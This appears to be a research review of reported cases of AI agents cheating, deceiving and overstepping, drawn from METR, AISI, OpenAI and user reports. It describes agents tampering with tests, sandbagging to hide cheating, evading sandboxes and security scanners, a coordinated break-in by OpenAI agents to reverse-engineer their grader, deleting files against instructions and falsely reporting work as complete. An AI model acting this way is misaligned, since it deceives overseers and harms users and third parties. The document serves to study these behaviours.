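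## What evaluators recorded when tasks were hard

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately include a temptation, which a model may recognise. Evaluators have also found agents cheating or going out of bounds when reviewing their work on tests of how well they write software or do research. These tests weren't designed to tempt the agents, so the cases are better evidence that agents do such things unprompted, but they are poor evidence of how often, because an incident is reported only if somebody notices it and decides to publish it.

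### An assessment of four companies

The largest collection of such cases accompanies METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored agents. METR investigated whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it survive a serious effort to shut it down.

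The agents' motive for taking more computing power is fairly modest. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video about the study, Wiblin explains that agents usually have a limited budget of computing power and can run out before they finish a task. Taking more would help them complete it and win approval. An agent that runs out could therefore seek more just to finish its task, although the video's written introduction describes rogue deployments as serving the agents' "own independent goals".

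Any participating company could leave at any point without METR disclosing it, and could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies had no right to approve the final report, though, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

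### Forty-four incidents

METR has catalogued 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and 2 from unnamed participating companies. METR scores each incident for overreach and for deception, and 25 involve both.

Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades the incidents within each level, rating overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover. The scores therefore partly reflect an agent's skill,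 so two agents with the same intention can get different scores if one is clumsier.

METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and after a quick review it put only the most interesting in the catalogue. For the public cases, it had a language model search documents and kept the incidents that had enough detail. Of these 24 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about Claude Mythos Preview, and 3 came from an OpenAI post. These counts reflect how much Anthropic publishes at least as much as how its models behave. The grader, Opus 4.7, is also an Anthropic model, and 7 of the public incidents involve it.

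In 5 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. It never effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. But the catalogue wouldn't include incidents that an agent had successfully hidden, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

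Most of the cases that 80,000 Hours describes from the report don't involve hacking. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead tampered with the test and disabled the timer, so the program appeared to run impossibly fast. Another, asked to recreate a program from scratch, tried to make its "new" version secretly run the original and pass on the answers. A trained habit of producing whatever a test accepts could explain both cases without a longer-term goal. The details that 80,000 Hours gives don't establish whether either agent was thinking about a grader.

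In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but the account provided for the task had run out of credit. Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the task called for GPT-3.5, but noted that the scorer tested only the outputs, not how Claude had produced them. It could have told the user that the account was empty. Instead, it searched online for somebody offering a free model and used that one. Claude understood the instruction, since it had just restated it. Its stated reason for setting the instruction aside was a belief about the scorer, which is how a reward-seeking agent would reason.

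In one of the more deceptive cases, an agent obtained the answer key that its work would be marked against. It deliberately made its own answer less accurate, reasoning that a perfect score might lead the human operator to realise that it had cheated. The agent was therefore considering what a person would find suspicious, as well as how a program would score its answer. This still counts as reward-seeking under a strict definition if the agent expected the person to reject a perfect answer. But an agent that wanted to avoid correction for some other reason would do the same, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which motive it had.

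Anthropic had slightly more evidence about a model that faced a very hard cryptographic puzzle. The model decided that finding the real solution would be too difficult, so it set out to trick the checker and built its exploit to delete itself afterwards. As it ran the clean-up commands, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's activations picked up features related to strategic manipulation, along with a description of the actions as a clean-up to avoid detection. This makes it unlikely that the model was just tidying up, but it doesn't show who the model expected to look or why it wanted to avoid being detected.

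### When the honest route closes

80,000 Hours quotes METR as finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". In the most extreme case, Opus 4.6 tried to game a programming task in about 80 percent of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. METR also found cheating on its longest tasks, in apparently successful runs that would have counted as evidence of skill if nobody had read the transcripts.

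Companies report much lower rates in their own documents. Wiblin attributes the difference to task difficulty, saying that cheating reaches these levels only when a task is very hard or impossible. The earlier calculation about crossing a boundary predicts this, because breaking a rule becomes more advantageous as the honest route becomes less likely to work. In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks, which is consistent with this explanation because every task there was impossible by permitted means. Agents seem to cheat most when they can't do the work but understand the set-up well.

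Task difficulty alone doesn't explain how often models lie about their work. According to OpenAI's own figures, cited by Wiblin, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 and 10 percent for its two predecessors. This is only one task, but all three models faced it, so something in their training must matter too.

METR found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. METR says it knows of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent did something egregious to gain lasting power, but its knowledge comes partly from what four companies chose to share. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment as evidence either way.

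The lack of signs of long-term power-seeking is still informative, because these agents were bad at hiding. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misaligned Claude and looking for ways around the company's monitoring. He collected 16 strategies that worked and 16 that didn't, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely do better than chance at telling them apart. When agents tried to conceal something, they tended to encode suspicious commands in ways that made them more conspicuous. METR also found that the most advanced models had to reason in words to manage hard tasks. An agent that was actively gathering power for the long run would probably have left signs of it. The lack of signs is much weaker evidence about an agent that wants power but expects an attempt to fail, since such an agent would have done nothing yet.

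### Three answers from one test

Cheating also makes the measurements people use to judge how dangerous a model could be less reliable. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

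METR then had to decide how to score those attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on the decision.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

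For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 16 hours. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent and its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. Leaving the cheats out gives three successes in six attempts, or 50 percent, which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours.

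Each of the three rules can distort the estimate. Counting a cheat as a failure could understate what the model can do, because it might have solved the task properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as a success treats skill at breaking a test as skill at the work. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. The highest figure is also an extrapolation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

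METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its best rivals. It also warns that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so the record rate applies to the model in a particular set-up.

METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had told it about incidents in the company's own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring was catching such incidents, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR also said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

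The argument is reasonable, but it makes the record hard to interpret. Frequent incidents suggest that monitoring works, while a clean record could mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides misbehaviour well. Inferring uncaught misbehaviour from caught misbehaviour also assumes that the two are about equally visible, but a model might try harder to hide power-seeking. METR says that ordinary tests before release can't settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. It did this evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the result as formal oversight.

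### Whether the models knew

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behaviour in its hacking tests. Agents must find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by attacking a simulated system, and the rules specify which systems they may attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the analysis tried to cheat in at least some runs. Some searched the web for solutions, some attacked systems other than the target, and some probed the testing software for the answer. AISI used another language model to detect these attempts and treats the counts as lower bounds.

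AISI did not find that more capable models cheated consistently more or less, and it suspects that the details of how developers train a model matter more than capability. In the workplace experiments, too, the more capable model of a pair sometimes behaved worse and sometimes didn't. However, a more capable model can do more damage with each attempt.

METR's definition of overreach requires an agent to act knowingly, but AISI's definition of cheating doesn't. When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Even models that acknowledged the action often called it allowed, which may be an excuse or, as AISI says, a genuine misunderstanding. The chain of thought often doesn't show whether a model knew either, because models often took the forbidden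 action without writing any reasoning about whether it was cheating. In other transcripts, a model asked itself whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which makes a misunderstanding much less likely. Some of AISI's cases therefore meet METR's definition, but its overall rates can't show how many.

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model working on it was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

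### What the Hugging Face agents were after

Something similar happened on a much larger scale at OpenAI in July 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag as proof. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified vulnerability doesn't allow the attack. The benchmark's developers didn't intend this, but it can be hard to tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable without trying it.

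Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' instructions clearly said to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail, so misunderstanding explains little of what followed.

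OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Most of the first agents to look for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. Within hours, the group worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. An agent whose only goal was the flag could have submitted it and stopped.

The agents held back from submitting the flag because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't running that check, and submitting the flag would have earned a perfect score. The agents didn't know this, so they spent days looking for a way to make a forbidden solution look legitimate. They turned to Hugging Face in the hope that records of other agents'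 runs would show how the scorer worked.

The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that learning how to trick the scorer seemed to matter more to the agents than finding legitimate solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. The Decoder had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, which is how their searches of private datasets would look to someone who couldn't see their reasoning.

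This is strong evidence of reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. The agents acted on detailed but false beliefs about the grader. In the o3 experiments, researchers had to plant a false belief to test whether behaviour would follow it, but these agents formed their own and kept acting on it after an agent with only a habit of fetching flags would have stopped. They also recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, so they can't have thought OpenAI wanted it.

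Training could instead have taught the model a broader habit of working until nothing seems to stand between it and a completed task, with a strict scorer as one more obstacle. Here, that habit would look nearly the same as reward-seeking, because the instructions said what would count as failure. To distinguish them, someone would need to tell the same model that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether it submits the flag and stops. Nobody has reported doing this with the internal model.

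The agents' behaviour fits a longer-run goal less well. At least a fifth of those in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but in every case the investigators saw, the aim was to trick the automated scorer rather than to deceive people. The agents didn't seem interested in hiding their chain of thought, the obvious thing to hide from OpenAI. One agent that organised much of the group's work hoped the break-in might let it swap its impossible target for an easier one. When others found no connection between Hugging Face and the targets, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that valued the access for its own sake, or for some later purpose, would have had a reason to continue.

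Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because some outside process killed them. They hadn't yet found a way to fool the scorer they imagined, so the evidence doesn't show what they would have done with their access after passing their tasks.

### What other agents added

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. On 11 July, after one agent demonstrated a working way in, participation among agents using the message board quickly climbed from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Greenblatt and the METR researchers counted 533 agents active in this period. Some of those that didn't quickly join may have been busy with something else or close to the end of their run.

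The 700 decisions weren't independent, because the agents read each other's messages, used each other's discoveries and gave each other work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to a single coordinator. The 90 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how likely one agent, alone with an impossible task, would be to attack an outside company. An agent that arrived late didn't have to think of the attack or start it, because hundreds of others were already using a method that worked.

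The investigators attribute the agents' willingness to a belief that research into cheating would be broadly useful to the group and to a general inclination to help their peers. Simple reward-seeking doesn't easily explain that inclination. Redwood Research's reward-on-the-episode seeker would help another agent only if this raised its own score. But some agents volunteered for experiments that benefited the others, even though they would almost certainly fail their own task if the idea didn't work.

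Some volunteers gave up less than it appears. Recruiters often picked agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen the flag and so expected the scorer to disqualify them. One recruiter pointed out to such an agent that it had no score left to lose. A reward-seeker in that position has no reason to refuse or to agree, so something else must explain why these agents agreed. They may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their agreement, but the investigation did not cover whether it does.

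Whatever its cause, the incident weakens Redwood Research's reassurance that a monitor that seeks only its own reward has no motive to cover for another copy. Copies of the same model cooperated for days on work they recognised as unethical, and some put their own tasks at risk for it. A model can evidently seek a grader's approval and still be disposed to help other agents, so developers who set one copy to watch another would need to know which tendency is stronger.

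The investigation also has no comparison group, because its data cover only agents that used the message board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, those are at most 6 percent of the total. The rest include agents that never discovered the board, and perhaps some with impossible tasks that tried for a while and reported that they were stuck. The number that did so would be one of the most useful to know, because it would show how much of the behaviour came from the impossible task and how much from contact with other agents.

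### What six days of access left open

The three investigators, including Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They could study about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, but their first dataset had only about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied a broader set after they pointed out the gaps. By the end, they estimated that they had over 90 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board.

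The investigators couldn't run the internal model that made up most of the group, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. This meant they couldn't do the most informative kind of test, which is to put the model back in the same position and change one thing. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in training in May. If agents earned high rewards with the help of the boards in some of those runs, RL may have strengthened this kind of cooperation, but the investigators' mandate didn't cover that question.

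Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught the copies making a number of errors. They also noticed that the copies often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make that agent's reasons sound better than they were. The investigators had no specific evidence that the copies lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either, since agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of them, though as far as anyone could tell, only in small tests.

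OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. These limitations cast little doubt on the central facts, such as the impossible tasks and the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, which left traces in thousands of messages as well as in the reasoning. They cast more doubt on claims about motive that depend on the tone of selected passages, including the claim that agents wanted to help their peers.

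According to The Decoder, METR says a fuller inquiry would require letting outside researchers run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour goes away. This could take months.

METR tentatively planned a second round of its four-company assessment for late 2026, which might have covered some of this ground, but no second report of that kind seems to have appeared by late November. METR's publications that autumn were narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the result, although it asked for no redactions. METR had far more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from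 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but that review concerns how far AI is speeding up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated the capabilities of models that were already public in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

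## What happened in ordinary use

Most of the agents that evaluators caught were working on tasks with a scorer. An agent doing a real job usually has a user and no scorer, so cases from ordinary use could help show whether overreach depends on having a scorer. But these cases are less well documented. The records are mainly one company's account of its own model, users' posts about their assistants, and the impressions of people who use agents heavily.

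### Two instructions about where to post

The long-running model that got out of its sandbox during the NanoGPT speedrun had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods and let staff use it on a limited, monitored basis. The company paused access after seeing behaviour that its existing tests had missed. The speedrun was an internal evaluation, so it wasn't purely everyday work, but the model had a real result to report, a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model.

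The model couldn't follow both OpenAI's instruction to post only to Slack and the contest's rule about pull requests, but it wasn't hard to tell which should take priority. The contest's rules are for anyone who wants an official entry, whereas the Slack instruction came from the people running the model and concerned this run. Posting to Slack would also have left a person free to submit the result later. The sandbox blocked outside access, which was consistent with the Slack instruction and a sign that the model had chosen the wrong instruction to follow, but the model spent an hour getting past the block.

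According to OpenAI, earlier models gave up on the pull request when the sandbox stopped them, which implies that they had also set out to open one. They seem to have resolved the conflict in the same wrong way but reacted differently to the block. OpenAI describes them as less persistent, but it also says that they didn't manage to find vulnerabilities, so part of the difference could be skill. OpenAI hasn't published how many attempts each model made before stopping, which would help to settle this.

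OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and training them to remember better reduced the unwanted behaviour, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much. This suggests that some of the behaviour came from forgetting, since better memory shouldn't help a model that remembers an instruction and decides to ignore it. But the training may also have rewarded the models for following instructions, in which case the improvement wouldn't be due to memory alone.

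One model split up a credential to get it past a security scanner. It had noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it was trying to recover them from the evaluation's servers. Forgetting doesn't explain this behavior. The model also told the user in its comments that it was working around the scanner, which counts against a hidden longer-run goal, since an agent protecting such a goal would have little reason to announce what it was doing. A habit of removing obstacles fits better, as does reward-seeking, because the private solutions would have helped the model score well.

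Deciding between the explanations for the speedrun would require the model's reasoning from the hour it spent on the sandbox. If the model restated the Slack instruction and carried on, it hadn't forgotten it. If it reasoned that whoever graded the run would look for a pull request, that would be evidence of reward-seeking. A more direct test of forgetting would be to run the task again and repeat the Slack instruction just before the upload. A second version could state which instruction takes priority. In Google DeepMind's experiment, that change ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown.

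OpenAI replayed some of its other incidents with new safeguards, including a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. In one missed case, a search had jammed the model's machine, and the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before taking effect. In another, the model launched a second coding agent with a setting called "yolo", which it didn't need for the job. Neither action would have gained the model anything lasting, and both look like poor troubleshooting.

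Access resumed with the safeguards in place, and OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. The model and the monitoring had both changed by then, so this doesn't show how the retrained model would behave without a monitor.

### The gym booking

In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Andrew Bird describes an assistant he built to book popular gym classes. He published the account on the blog of his employer, an Australian company that sells AI to businesses. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as a personal agent. The assistant found that the gym's software provider didn't properly check who was allowed to make certain requests, so it could book classes months before bookings opened and cancel other members' reservations.

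Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, based on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, recounts how Bird, who was fourth on a waitlist, asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent replied that the system had no checks on cancelling other people's reservations. It added, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and told him that he was now third. Bird asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't. It apologised and promised to leave other people's places alone. Bird then had it report the flaw to the software provider.

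If the messages are genuine, the agent knew the place was another person's, because it described it that way. The messages don't establish that it meant to take the place. Bird had asked whether something was possible, and the agent may have tried it to find out. It wrote that the cancellation "actually went through", as if it had half expected the system to refuse. On this reading, the agent misunderstood how far the question allowed it to go and ran a careless test on a stranger's booking.

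A trained habit of finishing tasks could have contributed, but the agent wasn't very persistent. It removed one person, which moved Bird up one place, then stopped and reported what it had done. If it had been determined to get him to the top, it would have removed the other two people ahead of him as well. The agent's openness about the removal also makes a longer-run goal unlikely.

Reward-seeking would require the agent to treat Bird's approval as a score, since there was no other apparent grader. An experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* gives some reason to doubt that it did. The researchers trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, but it stayed aligned in tests that had no clear grader. The experiment used one model that was deliberately trained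 to cheat, so other models might treat any user as a grader.

The agent's log would be useful here, with Bird's exact question, the agent's reasoning before the cancellation and any other routes it tried. If the log showed that the agent expected the request to fail, the careless test would be the best explanation. If it showed a plan to free up a place, the habit of finishing tasks would fit better. The software provider's log would show whether the cancellation happened at all.

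This last check is necessary because every account of the case goes back to Bird. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists only two reports, his post and the ABC story. His post describes cancelling reservations as something the agent could do, while the claim that it removed an actual person comes from the ABC story. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* notes that neither Anthropic nor the software's developer had responded to requests for comment. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, treated the case as an example of goal misalignment, but it relied on the ABC story and added no evidence. The flaw is plausible and the behaviour resembles what evaluators have recorded elsewhere, but the account of one user whose employer sells AI is weak evidence.

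### The deleted emails

Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had a similar agent sort her email in February 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced her posts about it. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages in bulk. It labelled one command a "nuclear option". That command was meant to discard everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue sent three messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer to stop it.

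Yue says the agent lost her instruction through compaction. When a run grows too long for the model to process at once, the harness replaces the older text with a summary. According to Fortune (2026), she had tried the same arrangement on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction, which would explain why the trial hadn't exposed the fault.

If the rule had disappeared from the text the model was working with, the original deletions were a misunderstanding. The model didn't knowingly break the rule, so they wouldn't count as overreach by METR's definition. The agent still had a cut-off date and a list of messages to keep, so it had kept the task of sorting the mail. Compaction can plausibly preserve the goal of a task while dropping a condition on how to carry it out.

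But the lost rule doesn't explain why the deletions continued after Yue told the agent to stop. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its current run of commands, or the model may have received them and continued. The screenshots show when she sent each message but not when the model received it. If the model read them and kept deleting, the later deletions would be overreach even if the first ones weren't.

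SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and had violated it. This seems to contradict the compaction explanation, but her question had just reminded the agent of the rule, and a model may well agree with an upset user. The reply is therefore weak evidence that the rule was still available during the deletions. AISI had similar difficulty getting reliable accounts from models after its hacking tests.

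Another possibility is that the agent had an instruction to act on its own initiative. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that someone suggested this to Yue. She replied that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't worked that part out. If one remained, compaction could have left the agent with an instruction to act and none to wait.

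The most useful evidence would be the summary that the harness wrote during compaction. If it left out Yue's rule, her explanation is probably right, but a trained habit of finishing the task becomes more likely if the rule was included. The harness's log should also show whether the stop messages reached the model in time. Nothing specific supports reward-seeking or a longer-run goal here, since nobody has reported that the model reasoned about a score or tried to keep control of the mailbox.

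Yue could have prevented the deletions without knowing their cause by giving the agent permission to read messages but not delete them. The gym's software provider could likewise have checked who owned a reservation before cancelling it. Neither measure depends on what motivates an agent or how well it remembers its instructions.

### What thousands of complaints can show

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. The project gathers posts from GitHub, where users report software faults, and from the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. It also gathers posts from X and records from the AI Incident Database, but leaves them out of its published figures because of restrictions on republishing. A language model assigns each report to one or more categories, and the figures include only reports where its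 confidence was at least 0.9. These are some of the categories.

| Label | Share of all reports | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4% | 87 |
| Test tampering | 1.2% | 45 |

The categories overlap, so the full list has 4,902 labels for 3,607 reports. For example, an agent that wipes a folder while tidying up can count under both overeagerness and destructive actions. The last three categories in the table together cover less than 10 percent of the reports. The second-largest category, "other misalignment", is a catch-all, so for a large part of the collection the labels give little information about what went wrong.

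The project also rates the harm in each report. It classes 121 reports, or 3.4 percent, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, and almost 79 percent as negligible or minor. These are percentages of complaints, and nobody knows how many agent runs produced them, so they don't show how often agents cause severe harm. If the 121 severe cases came from a million runs, the rate would be about one in 8,000. If they came from a billion, it would be about one in eight million. Both rates would leave out cases that nobody posted about.

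The mix of categories is also unreliable, because users are more likely to notice and report missing files than a worthless test, which they may never discover. Overeagerness has about seven times as many reports as reward hacking, but the true ratio could be very different. The confidence threshold may distort the mix further if the classifier recognises some kinds of misbehaviour more easily than others. A confidence of 0.9 also can't be taken to mean that the classifier is right 90 percent of the time unless someone has checked its labels against human judgements.

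The site labels its entries "Reports, not verified events", so they are weaker evidence than the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue. Still, thousands of complaints from people doing their own work make it unlikely that agents overstep only in hacking tests. The complaints can't show how often agents overstep knowingly, because the site uses one label for an agent that ignored a rule, an agent that lost the rule and an agent whose user never stated one.

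The project's accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the whole collection as examples of reward hacking, although the project's classifier gives that label to only 217 reports. The essay uses the term for a family of behaviours that supposedly share a cause. Developers train agents heavily to complete tasks, and on this view the agents learn that they earn more reward by breaking a safeguard and finishing than by respecting it and leaving the task undone. The hypothesis is reasonable, and the agent that OpenAI rewarded for altering a post's timestamp shows how agents could learn this. But the reports contain no information about training. If compaction caused the deletions in Yue's inbox, a complaint about them could easily get the overeagerness label without reward playing any part.

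### Apparent success on work that is hard to check

Agents can fail their users by doing too little as well as too much. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April 2026 that agents often do too little and make it look like enough. He calls this apparent-success-seeking, a fairly general tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. It resembles reward-seeking, but the target is the appearance of success rather than the reward itself. Greenblatt doubts that the models have one coherent goal of this kind. He thinks a large part of the behaviour, perhaps most of it, comes from a collection of motives that performed well in training.

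Greenblatt's evidence is mostly his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something to finish. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no. He then explicitly told it to remove the old versions, and it again left the job unfinished without telling him.

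An agent setting up new machines ran a script that printed errors, then reported that the job was done. Another agent built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. But when he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw at once.

Greenblatt also tried to stop agents from quitting early by setting up his harness so that an agent could end its run only by printing a statement that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. Agents sometimes printed the statement when it was false. Others explained unfinished work by citing time limits that didn't exist. Using a second model as a reviewer helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewer too.

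The models quickly admitted problems when asked, which suggests that they had the relevant information or could easily get it by looking again. Greenblatt acknowledges that this doesn't prove they had it in mind when they wrote their reports. Asking about problems also hints that there is one. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues in work that had none, and it repeatedly asked him which issue he was hinting at. A fair test would ask the same question of agents that had done the work properly and count how many invented a problem.

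He also acknowledges other limits. He gives agents unusually large and difficult jobs, often outside normal software engineering, and runs them for long periods without supervision. He expects the problems to be much rarer when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary coding. He can't always tell whether a model is misaligned or just not good enough at the job. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task, but he chose the tasks and doesn't know how far the figure applies elsewhere. In the later file-review experiments by Smyth and colleagues, more than half of the runs ended with a misleading report, which supports his general point under more ordinary conditions.

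Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is training on tasks that graders can't check well. If a grader often misses a skipped step but notices a failed one, an agent scores better by skipping the step and not mentioning it. If he is right, RL could teach agents to get past every obstacle when completion is easy to verify, and to stop early and write a confident summary when it isn't. OpenAI's model spent an hour trying to open a pull request, which is easy to verify, while Greenblatt's agents skipped the parts of their work that were hard to check. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models came from different companies and did different jobs, but it counts against the idea that agents have a general drive to complete tasks at any cost.

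He has also seen agents use access keys they shouldn't have, delete files or cross security boundaries to finish a job, though much less often than he has seen them oversell their work. He thinks the two problems are related or have a similar cause. One test would be to tell agents that a reviewer will run the whole product from start to finish. Overselling should fall if it depends on what an agent thinks a reviewer can see, and change much less if it is a fixed habit of writing confident summaries.

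Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that the specific problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, and about a 45 percent chance that they would be almost completely gone. He expected similar behaviour to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that agents still often cheat on the tests of their work, and sometimes do so even while citing instructions not to. Cheating on tests is a different problem from overselling work that nobody can test, so the report doesn't settle his forecast.

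### How far to discount the stories

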